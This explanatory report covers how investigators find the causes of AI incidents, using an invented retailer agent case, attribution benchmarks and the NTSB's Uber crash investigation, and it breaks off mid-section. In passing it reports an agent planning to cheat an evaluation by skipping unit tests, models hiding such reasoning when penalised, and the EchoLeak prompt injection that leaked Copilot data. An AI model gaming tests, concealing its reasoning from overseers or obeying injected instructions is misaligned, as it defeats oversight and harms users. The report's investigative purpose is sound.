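# Speed and Rigor in Finding the Causes of AI Incidents

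## What does it mean to find the cause of an AI incident?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Investigators collect the records, work out the order of events, and try to identify which conditions produced the harm and which changes would prevent it from happening again, much as they would after a plane crash or a data breach. AI systems complicate each of these steps, and the people waiting for an answer usually want it before there is enough evidence to give one.

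We can explain most of the vocabulary with an invented case. An online retailer runs an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. A developer supplies the model, and a separate vendor sells the connector that links the agent to the retailer's customer database. One evening, an employee tells the agent to clear out duplicate accounts before a marketing campaign. The agent treats accounts that share a postal address as duplicates, calls the vendor's delete function, and removes 40,000 records in eleven minutes. Most of them belong to real customers who live with another customer. A week earlier, the vendor had made deletions permanent, whereas users could previously undo them for thirty days. The retailer's nightly backup had stopped running two days before that change.

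Complaints arrive in the morning, and the engineer on call begins with triage, a quick first sorting of the event by severity, likely type and who must respond. She then shuts off the agent's access as containment, which means stopping further harm before anyone knows the cause. She also saves the transcript, the record of the agent's actions and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model wrote out before it acted. At noon a spokesperson tells a reporter that the AI model malfunctioned. That statement is an attribution, a public or official claim that a particular factor or party caused the incident. It may turn out to be right, but nobody has tested it yet.

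### Definitions of an AI incident

If the engineer had cut off access after the agent listed the accounts but before it deleted any, the event would have been a near miss, one that could have become an incident but did not. Organizations differ on whether to count near misses as incidents. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) was written for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. It limits incidents to events that cause actual harm, which can be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It classes near misses as "AI hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases, does include near misses. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor,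 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated.

The retailer's loss qualifies under both definitions, since Perset and Aranda count financial and reputational harm to organisations as harm to property. The case where the engineer steps in in time would be a hazard under the OECD's definition and an incident under the database's. If the connector itself had refused to delete more than a hundred records at a time, the event would usually not count even as a near harm in the database, because Atherton and McGregor exclude cases where a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The database's definition says "alleged" because entries record public allegations without a ruling on whether they are true.

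*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) noted that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that definitions were still split between those that require harm and broader ones. Laws add narrower categories to determine what companies must report. Incident counts from two sources therefore can't be compared without checking what each source counts as an incident.

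### Trigger, contributing factors and root causes

The immediate trigger is the last event before the harm, in this case the agent's call to the delete function. It is the easiest cause to find because the log records it with a timestamp, but it is often the least useful.

Contributing factors are conditions that made the incident more likely or worse. The retailer's case has at least five: a vague instruction, a credential that let the agent delete live records when the job only required flagging them, the lack of a human approval step, the vendor's change to the delete function, and a backup that didn't work. A sixth might be an earlier gap in testing. The developer had hired an evaluation partner, an outside company that builds or runs tests of a developer's models, and those tests never covered bulk deletion.

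A root cause is an underlying condition that, if corrected, would prevent the incident from happening again. An incident may have several, and this one could have one at each company. The retailer may have nobody reviewing the permissions an agent receives, the vendor may habitually change what a function does without telling customers, and the developer's training may have rewarded finishing a task over checking with the user. Each company will also be inclined to stop investigating once it traces the problem to another company.

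Causal terms differ between fields. The US National Transportation Safety Board closes an investigation by adopting a "probable cause", its formal causal finding. European railway investigators use "contributing factor" more narrowly. The EU Agency for Railways' *Contributing Factor* defines the term to exclude anything whose removal would have prevented the event. The dead backup would still be a contributing factor, because the agent would have deleted the records anyway and the backup affected only the severity of the loss. The over-broad credential would need a stronger label. The wider sense of "contributing factor" suits the early stages of an AI investigation, when nobody can yet say which conditions were decisive.

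*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the factors into three groups. System factors come from how people built the agent: training data, learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions included in every use) and the scaffolding (the code that links the model to its tools). Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as the wording of the task, the tools available and the information the agent could see. Cognitive errors are failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. They are the most immediate causes of the harm, but they arise from the system and its context. In the retailer's case, "the agent misunderstood what a duplicate is" describes a cognitive error. An investigation that stops there can recommend only a better model, while one that examines the contextual factors can identify things the retailer and the vendor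 could change this week.

Sometimes the factors do not reduce to one defect. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the problem. Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. Microsoft's security team considers it normal that an investigation of an AI system may narrow the list of contributing factors without isolating a single fault, and says the response has to go ahead regardless.

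### The but-for test

The usual first test of a causal claim is whether the harm would have happened without the factor in question. The US Ninth Circuit's jury instruction for employment discrimination cases, *10.3 Civil Rights—Title VII—Disparate Treatment—“Because of” Defined* (2022), describes this test as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. Its example is a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. Each failure is a but-for cause of the collision, and neither has to be the sole or primary cause.

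The retailer's factors behave the same way:

- With a narrower credential, the delete call fails.
- With an approval step, the employee sees the figure of 40,000 and stops.
- With the old delete function, the retailer restores everything before lunch.
- With a working backup, it loses a day of updates.
- With a clearer instruction, the agent probably merges only exact matches.

Five factors pass the test, or six if the model's own misreading is counted. The test does not rank these causes, so the spokesperson's statement that the model malfunctioned could be accurate and still mislead. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a reporting form for the OECD that allows for more than one cause. Someone reporting an incident can tick several links between the AI system and the harm, including direct cause, contributing factor, failure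 to act and human error.

The test is also known to fail when either of two problems would have been enough to cause the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the case of two contractors who independently fail to deliver essential building supplies on time. If only one had failed, the building would still have been late, so by this test neither contractor caused the delay, which seems plainly wrong. Similarly, suppose the retailer's backup job had stopped and, separately, the key needed to read the backup files had expired. Fixing only one of these problems would not have saved any data, so neither would count as a cause.

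One fix is what legal theorists call the NESS test, which asks whether a factor was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the harm. A permanent deletion and a stopped backup job are together enough to lose the records, whether or not the key has expired. The stopped job is a necessary part of that set, so it counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the expired key. To apply the test, an investigator changes factors in combination as well as one at a time.

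Critics of the NESS test object that it relies on dependable generalisations about which conditions are sufficient for which outcomes, and that human decisions do not follow such settled patterns. Some of them prefer to ask whether a factor was "substantial", though that presupposes an idea of what a cause is. Language models raise a similar difficulty. A clearer instruction might prevent the deletion in 95 runs out of 100 but not in the other five, so the answer to the but-for question is a probability. Atherton and McGregor already word their test this way, asking whether the harm would "probably" have occurred in much the same form without the AI system.

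### Cause, blame and liability

Investigators can ask three separate questions about the deletion: what produced it, who did something they should not have done, and who must pay for it or face a penalty. The answers can differ. The employee who typed the instruction is a but-for cause but did nothing unusual. A manager who ignored nine days of backup alerts would deserve blame even if no record had gone missing. The retailer may owe its customers compensation even if the vendor's change caused most of the damage.

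According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. The law makes employers answer for their employees and owners for their dangerous dogs, and a trespasser can be liable without damaging anything. Someone who does cause harm is legally responsible only if their conduct is of a kind that the law forbids or treats as a source of liability, and if the harm is not too remote from that conduct. Modern law holds only people and legal entities such as companies responsible, so a finding that an AI agent caused an incident can be correct without identifying anyone who is liable.

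Aviation investigators have worked on this separation for decades. In 2008, a meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, recommended defining "causes" so that identifying them "does not imply the assignment of fault" (*Report on Agenda Item 1.4*). The aerospace manufacturers' international council, ICCAIA, wanted to go further and replace "cause" with "contributing factors" in final reports. It argued that accidents often result from a string of events and that judicial authorities might read "cause" as pointing to culprits. Manufacturers had an obvious interest in the softer wording, but the confusion they described is real. To avoid it, Atherton and McGregor warn their own editors that calling a system "implicated" does not mean that it was solely responsible, that its developer broke the law, or that anyone has proved a technical defect.

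### Decisions that wait on the cause

How much certainty a decision needs depends mainly on what a wrong guess would cost and whether anyone could undo it.

| Decision | What the retailer has to know | Certainty needed about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Which system is doing the harm and how to cut it off | Low: a plausible suspicion is enough |
| Warning others | Whether other users of the model or connector face the same danger | Low to moderate: a warning can describe the symptom and leave the mechanism open |
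| Repair | Which changes would prevent a recurrence | Moderate for a temporary block, high for a lasting fix |
| Public explanation | What happened, and which parts are still conjecture | Little for the bare events, a great deal for naming a culprit |
| Sanctions | Who did what, and whether it breached a duty | Usually the highest, since a penalty is hard to take back |

Sanctions vary more than the table suggests. If the vendor's contract required notice of changes, the retailer may be able to penalise the vendor for not giving it, without proving that the lack of notice contributed to the loss. A claim for the value of the lost records, however, would depend mainly on proving that causal link.

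Microsoft advises putting containment first and investigating alongside it, with the aim of reducing active harm within the first hour. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a presentation from the investment firm In-Q-Tel, adds that understanding the cause can take weeks, so every AI system should have a plan for that period before it goes into use. However, successful containment is weak evidence about causes. When the engineer shuts off the agent and the deletions stop, she learns that the agent was part of the chain, but nothing about the role of the credential, the vendor's change or the instruction.

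### Why AI incidents are hard to reconstruct

In ordinary software, an investigator can often reproduce a fault by replaying the input, then confirm a repair by checking that the fault no longer occurs. Microsoft's security team warns that this approach fails with AI, because a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow. If the retailer gives the agent the same instruction on a copy of the database, the agent may ask what counts as a duplicate instead of deleting anything. That run would show little more than that the deletion was not inevitable. Investigators need many runs, and they may use resampling, which means re-running the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often with edited evidence, to see whether its behavior changes.

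The system under investigation may also have changed since the incident. The developer can update or withdraw the model, and the vendor can quietly restore the old delete function. A new system prompt alone can change how the system behaves. Ezell and colleagues cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began raising alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone modified its system prompt. A useful snapshot therefore has to include the prompt, scaffolding and tools as well as the model's version number.

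Different companies often hold these pieces. In the invented case, the retailer has the instruction and the transcript, the vendor has the connector's logs, and only the developer can say how it trained the model. More generally, Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single organisation can see every sign of harm. Some records may not exist, because many AI systems log little and delete early to protect users' privacy. Microsoft notes that these settings leave less evidence after an incident. Outsiders have even less evidence. Public incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which, as Ezell and colleagues observe, usually leave out sensitive material such as the chain of thought.

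Even a complete transcript may not show why an agent took a harmful action. Suppose the agent wrote that accounts with the same address must be duplicates, and then deleted them. Its written reasoning may or may not reveal its intent. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought showed that it planned to cheat on an evaluation by skipping unit tests, but they also cite a finding that penalizing models for reasoning about such cheating can lead them to hide the behavior. The deletion may therefore have been a mistake, in which the model did harm without realizing it, or misalignment, in which the model knew it was violating what its users or developers intended and went ahead. Model forensics uses experiments and analysis to try to distinguish between such explanations and establish why a model took a harmful action. The answer affects the repair, since a clearer definition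 of "duplicate" might prevent the mistake but would do little about a model that had understood the instruction and disregarded it.

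## What can early signals show about a cause?

In the first hours after the deletion, the retailer's engineer makes her first triage judgment from customers' complaints, any monitoring alerts, the agent's log and a list of recent changes. These signals come quickly because nobody has to run an experiment to get them. They show that something went wrong, and roughly where, much better than they show why.

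### Complaints and press reports

AI services seem to rely on people to report incidents more than other software does. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of Microsoft's internal incident tickets about generative AI services, such as Azure OpenAI, with an equal number about its other cloud services. The tickets dated from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers or customers reported 38.3% of the AI incidents and 13.7% of the others, and automated monitors caught the rest. The study counts any service failure that received a ticket as an incident, so it includes many outages and slow responses that would not meet the OECD's definition.

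Some of the gap is probably because the AI services were new. Nearly half of them (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service. The data also end in early 2024, so the share may have changed since. But a monitor that counts errors will always have trouble detecting nonsense that a model returns without an error, and users often noticed these cases. People also raised fewer false alarms about the AI services than the monitors did (6.6% against 11.0%).

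A complaint can establish that harm occurred, when it began and what it looked like to the person affected. Several complaints together may suggest a hypothesis. If the retailer's callers all live with another customer, the engineer has a reason to check how the agent defined a duplicate. She can't infer how many accounts were lost from the number of calls, though, because customers who haven't tried to log in don't know their accounts are gone.

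Complaints are a poor guide to an incident's cause. Chen and colleagues labelled the symptoms and causes of high-severity incidents by hand and found that the same symptom could have several different causes. For example, gibberish from a language model sometimes came from a faulty graphics processor, so a customer could describe the symptom accurately and still be wrong to blame the model.

Press reports usually contain even less technical detail, and public incident databases draw heavily on them. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle and similar injuries, one with unexpected braking and the other with a misidentified stop sign. In a database that recorded only the vehicle and the harm, the two could easily look like the same kind of failure.

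### Public reaction

Public anger is evidence that harm occurred, and it pressures companies and officials to name someone responsible. It is weak evidence about who or what caused the harm, partly because how much people blame one party depends on who else was involved.

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A main driver and a backup driver shared control, and each could be a human or a machine. In one version, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into the pedestrian, so only the backup made an error. In another, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene, so both made errors.

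When only one driver erred, participants blamed that driver, and blame did not differ significantly between human and machine drivers. When both erred, they blamed the machine less than the human. In the first study, which had 786 participants, a machine that was the main driver received a mean blame rating of 57.2 when its backup was human and 68.0 when its backup was another machine, although it had behaved identically. In the second study, a fully autonomous car received 75.6. The 382 participants who judged shared-control cars gave lower ratings, 59.5 for a machine with a human backup and 48.5 for a machine backing up a human. A third study used dilemmas in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, and the effect disappeared among the 586 participants who judged shared-control cars.

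Awad and colleagues asked participants to rate blame and causal responsibility separately, but the ratings differed so little that they merged them. Investigators who want to separate cause from fault should therefore expect the public to treat them as one question. The researchers compare their results with the fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in May 2016. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed a white trailer against a bright sky. The press still focused on the driver, partly because of a rumor that a Harry Potter film had been playing in the car, though nobody found evidence for it.

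Later work partly supports this pattern. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) found that people hold drivers responsible even for crashes that they could not reasonably have avoided. But *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed an automated vehicle more than a human driving a car, however difficult the situation. The difference may depend on whether a person shared control and was available to blame. If that carries over from cars to AI agents, which these experiments did not test, the employee who typed the retailer's instruction risks being blamed even for an incident they could not reasonably have avoided.

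### Automated alerts

An alert fires when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. One of Microsoft's monitors, for instance, opens a ticket when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour. Such an alert gives a reliable time and place, and the details attached to it sometimes contain the cause, though it may not be prominent. In one ticket that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the most common entry, with 52 occurrences, recorded failed calls to another service. The root cause, an application's expired access keys, was in an entry with six occurrences.

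Alert thresholds can also produce both false alarms and missed incidents. The false alarm rate for AI services was 11.0%, compared with 3.8% for Microsoft's other services, and a more sensitive threshold would raise it. The AI services also had less monitoring coverage, with about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with about 74 for the other services. The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The retailer's agent could have deleted all 40,000 records without triggering an alert for failed calls, because every call succeeded.

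AI providers add monitors that read content. Sidhu and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which fast filters screen a model's inputs and outputs, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and providers periodically review pooled logs for patterns that both missed. These monitors can catch harmful outputs that an error count would miss. But they identify only the text that matched, and staff have to check the alerts by hand, which becomes harder as alerts increase.

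### Recent changes

When a working service fails, recent changes are a natural place to look for the cause. Configuration problems accounted for 24.5% of the root causes in Microsoft's high-severity AI incidents and code bugs for 21.5%, and updates introduced some of these. Engineers ended 15.2% of the incidents by rolling back to an earlier version.

A successful rollback is better evidence of a cause than the date of a change, because it comes close to the but-for test of whether the incident would have happened without that change. It can still mislead, since 19.7% of the incidents cleared up without any intervention, and a rollback tried during some of those would have appeared to work. The fix that ends an incident also doesn't always match its cause. Engineers under time pressure preferred faster remedies, so only 7.6% of the fixes were code changes, although code bugs caused about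 three times that share of the incidents.

Some causes never appear on a list of changes. The expired access keys stopped working on their end date without anyone changing them. The retailer's over-broad credential had presumably been there since the agent's first day, and the vendor's new delete function would appear only on the vendor's list. A list can also contain the whole cause and still be hard to use, as OpenAI found with its flattering GPT-4o update.

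Companies have tried to automate this search. In 2024 Meta reported that a tool using a language model to rank recent code changes found the root cause in 42% of test cases at the start of an investigation. Models have advanced by several generations since then, so this result doesn't show how well current tools perform.

### The first triage judgment

Triage has to rely on early signals. At Microsoft, the first team assigned to an AI incident was usually the right one. About 9% of the AI incidents that monitors detected were reassigned to another team, compared with 14.3% of those that people reported. The rate was lower for monitor-detected incidents partly because an alert's title names the affected service.

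Sending a ticket to the right team doesn't identify the cause. The retailer could correctly give the case to its database team, which is best placed to recover the records, even though the database worked as designed. The first guess at the type of event is less dependable. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the field has no standard classification for AI incidents, and that the AI Incident Database hosts several schemes because reasonable people may classify the same event differently.

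One of those schemes, which classifies incidents by the system's goals, methods and failures, marks every label as "known" or "potential". A triage form could do the same with very little extra work. Without such a mark, people can easily mistake a guess the engineer entered in the morning for a finding by the evening.

### Logs and automated failure attribution

Logs are the most informative early signal. They can show the order of events, which component acted, and what information it had at the time. They can also rule out explanations. For example, if the agent's own call listed 40,000 accounts, the connector did not expand a smaller request. But a log may be incomplete or altered, and a search through thousands of transcripts can miss the relevant one.

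Reading logs is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In automated failure attribution, a program reads the log of a failed run by several cooperating agents and identifies the agent and step at fault. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, but another overlooked *Demon Slayer* when it compared the lists at step 16. The failure should be attributed to step 16, although the error became visible at step 19, when the system answered five instead of six.

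The standard test for such programs is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They define the fault with a version of the but-for test. An agent's action in a failed run is a "decisive error" if replacing it with a correct one, and letting the later steps adjust, would make the run succeed. When several actions qualify, the answer is the agent and step of the earliest one.

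That last rule is a convention that makes scoring possible, but it limits the method's answers to steps taken by an agent. In the retailer's case, a perfect program would identify the moment when the agent decided what counted as a duplicate, but not the missing approval step or the broken backup, because neither was an action in the log.

Who&When contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them. They were at first unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and settled the doubtful ones by discussion. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a language model read the logs. Reading the whole log at once worked best for identifying the agent at fault, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, and reading it step by step worked best for identifying the step where the error occurred, with 14.2%. Random guessing, averaged the same way, scores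 about 21% and 12%, so the best results were well above chance for the agent but only slightly above it for the step.

Later methods did much better at finding the step. On the part of the benchmark with automatically assembled teams of agents, a 2025 method called RAFFLES reached 51.6%, and *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) raised that to 55.2%. In the 2026 method, one model maps which outputs in the log fed into which later steps, and another traces the failure backward through the map. Deng and colleagues also built a graph of dependencies, and did better on the benchmark as a whole. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler program, trained to rank the steps of a log by their wording.

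| Method | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best of their three methods | Who&When, average of both parts | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, automatically assembled teams of agents | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built team of agents | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all 184 failures | 72.3% | 52.7% |
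| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 planted errors | 85.4% (89 runs) | 80.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 6,257 planted errors | not listed | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant, 218 natural failures | not listed | 27.1% |

Programs score highest on planted errors. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro was built by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. This gives firmer labels than expert opinion but probably also makes the task easier. The planted-error logs that Duan and colleagues used average about six records each, while TraceElephant's natural failures average 27 steps. Planted faults may also contain traces of how they were made. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *CatchBench* that a mechanical check could spot every fault in one of their own planted sets, and they did not count that set as evidence.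 The Who&When and TraceElephant figures are the relevant ones for an investigator with a real failure, and on those the best programs still miss the exact step about half the time or more.

A program may score poorly because the log lacks the information it needs. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% when programs could read full traces, including what each agent received, instead of outputs alone. The log's layout can also affect the score. In tests by Bakish and colleagues, one older model's step accuracy rose from 20.6% to 48.4% when they grouped consecutive steps by the same agent.

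Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can use a finished transcript, however detailed, to distinguish a cause of a failure from something that merely accompanied it. In a collection of simulated attacks on agents that they examined, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from outside services. But 84.6% of the test tasks placed the attack there to begin with, so the high share of successes does not show that these responses are a weak point. They conclude that a causal claim needs a re-run in which only the suspected factor changes.

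Automated attribution is still useful for deciding where to look first, provided that the investigator treats its answer as a lead and also looks outside the log. The program by Deng and colleagues came within three steps of the labelled error in 71.7% of the Who&When cases. An investigator can check the seven steps in that range much faster than a hundred.

### The records an investigator needs

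Ezell and colleagues list records that would let someone test a suspected cause. They separate what should go into every incident report from more sensitive material that companies should keep and provide on request.

| Records | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted log, or the parts that are not sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and the surrounding code, with timestamps and anonymized user and session identifiers |
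| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and settings such as random seeds | Training and evaluation records, a change log for each version, and secure access to the version involved |
| Tool information | Each tool's name and version, what it lets the agent do, and what credentials it requires | What the agent attempted, what the tool returned, how the agent gained access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

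In the retailer's case, the agent's call to the delete function could look the same in the transcript before and after the vendor made deletions permanent. Investigators would need the tool's version and documentation to see the change.

Ezell and colleagues apply their scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories contained enough information to list likely contributing factors, but not to determine whether Copilot failed to identify the hidden commands as malicious or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Answering that question would require the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's written reasoning.

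Some of the necessary records are easy to overlook. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state and continued from it. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. They differed because the snapshots left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Saving the seed that started the sequence was not enough, and comparing the copies only with each other would have hidden the problem.

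Many of these records also expire. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. It had agreements with some approved customers to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that companies can extend for an investigation. The retailer would therefore need to ask the developer and the vendor within the first few days to preserve their records, before it knows which records it will need.

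## How do accident investigation boards work out causes?

Aviation investigators have dealt with perishable evidence for much longer than anyone who works on AI. They work in a fixed order, securing the records first, publishing the bare facts early and determining the cause last. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, makes this order an international standard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) follows much the same order and investigates railway, ship, pipeline and selected road accidents as well as aircraft accidents. One of those road accidents, in 2018, involved an Uber test car that was driving itself, so the NTSB has fully investigated a death in which an AI system played a part.

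### From notification to final report

The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. Annex 13, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), requires that country to notify the countries of the aircraft's registration, operator, designer and manufacturer as fast as it can, even if details are missing. The country must also guard the wreckage and photograph or otherwise preserve any evidence that might disappear. The investigator in charge has unrestricted control over the evidence, including the flight recorders.

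The lead country sends the others a preliminary report within 30 days. When an accident attracts unusual public attention, ICAO recommends publishing a written preliminary report in the same period, and releasing facts in the first few days so that the information in circulation is as accurate as possible. The published report contains established facts and describes the investigation's progress, but it does not have to give a cause.

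At any stage, even before they have established a cause, investigators must recommend whatever preventive action they think others need to take promptly. For example, if they find a cracked part in the wreckage, they can call for inspections of the whole fleet before they know whether the crack caused the crash.

Investigators then have to identify causes, contributing factors or both. ICAO uses "contributing factor" more broadly than Europe's railway investigators do, and asks for the deeper systemic factors as well as the immediate ones. The other countries get 30 days to comment on the draft, or 60 if they ask. The lead country must either revise the draft in response or, if the commenting country prefers, attach the comments to the report. It should publish the final report within twelve months "if possible", and otherwise must publish a progress statement on each anniversary. It must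 reopen a closed case if significant new evidence emerges.

At the NTSB, staff write a draft report, and the board, which has five members when every seat is filled, debates it in a public meeting. As the last step, the members vote on the findings, the recommendations and the probable cause. A member can also file a separate statement.

### The party system

No board can employ an expert on every engine, aircraft and piece of software, so the NTSB invites the companies and agencies connected with an accident to join the investigation as parties. Their engineers work in fact-finding groups, each led by an NTSB investigator. The parties may not send lawyers or insurers. They can check the facts and propose findings, but they take no part in the NTSB's analysis or vote.

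Parties also give up control over what they publish. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had released details before investigators vetted them. Tesla said it had withdrawn. Similarly, under Annex 13, airlines and manufacturers can supply advisers to the national representatives, but the advisers may not reveal findings without the lead country's consent.

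In the Uber case, the parties were Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation, all of which had a stake in the result. But only Uber could supply the car's sensor data and a playback of how its software had interpreted that data. The NTSB checked what it could against an independent record and found that Uber's data on the car's motion agreed with data from Volvo's control modules.

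### The separation from blame

Annex 13 makes prevention the only purpose of investigations and requires the lead country to keep them separate from any proceedings about blame or liability. This is because people who expect their words to reach a prosecutor will say less. Investigators therefore may not hand over witness statements or cockpit voice recordings for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current and future investigations.

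US law similarly bars anyone suing for damages from using the NTSB's accident report as evidence. The bar does not cover the investigators' separate factual records, so a court can use the same data to reach its own view. Police and prosecutors run their own inquiries, which may begin the same night.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. An Uber employee, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, sat behind the wheel.

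The next day, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that it would have been "difficult to avoid this collision in any kind of mode", human or automated. She suspected that Uber was not at fault, and *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault for Its Self-Driving Car* (Jenkins, 2018) spread her view more widely that evening. Moir had called it preliminary, and KTAR, a Phoenix radio station, reported that she would not rule out charges against the operator. According to the Phoenix New Times, she based her view on a video from the car, in which Herzberg seemed to step out of the shadows, and on the operator's statement that it had been "like a flash".

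Both pieces of evidence were misleading. On March 22, police officers and NTSB investigators went back to the road at night. One officer stood near the crash site in dark clothes with a bicycle, and another, driving the same SUV, could see her from 637 feet before the point of impact. This was an easier task than the operator's, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. But the investigators also found that the street was considerably brighter than it looked in the video. Records from a streaming service showed that a television show had been playing on the operator's account throughout the trip.

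In a preliminary report published on May 24, 2018, the NTSB said that the software had detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact and had determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard. According to Uber, emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving. The NTSB did not name a probable cause. Some of these early details later needed correction. The software could brake hard in some emergencies, but only after a one-second pause, and only if braking within its limits would prevent the crash altogether.

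The NTSB published its full account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, on November 19, 2019. The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. It labeled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle, switching several times but never labeling her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, paused for one second as designed, and then sounded an alarm. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

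While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The investigators then asked why so much depended on one person's attention. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Uber had put two people in each car but cut this to one about five months before the crash. It filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the footage, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It had no safety division or formal safety plan.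 Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing a self-driving car with an operator inside.

The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails, as contributing factors. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture at Uber. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

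This wording of the probable cause gives the operator more prominence than the rest of the report does, and a reader who saw only this statement would miss most of what the investigators thought should change. Of the 19 findings, 11 concern Uber's software, decisions or safety management, and two the operator's inattention. All six recommendations are for organizations: two for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), two for Arizona, one for an association of state motor vehicle officials and one for Uber.

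In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminally charging Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. Moir's guess about Uber's fault therefore came close to predicting the criminal outcome, but it was wrong about whether anyone could have avoided the crash.

### Four ways to analyze the same crash

The NTSB collected enough facts about the Tempe crash to allow several named methods of causal analysis to be tried on it, though it did not organize its own report around one.

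The **five whys** method comes from Toyota's factories. A team starts with the harm, asks why it happened, then asks why of each answer. For example, Uber's car hit Herzberg because the operator didn't brake. She didn't brake because she was looking down, and she was looking down because she was distracted by a phone and usually didn't need to intervene. Nobody had corrected the habit because Uber rarely checked its videos, and it rarely checked them because it had no one whose main job was safety.

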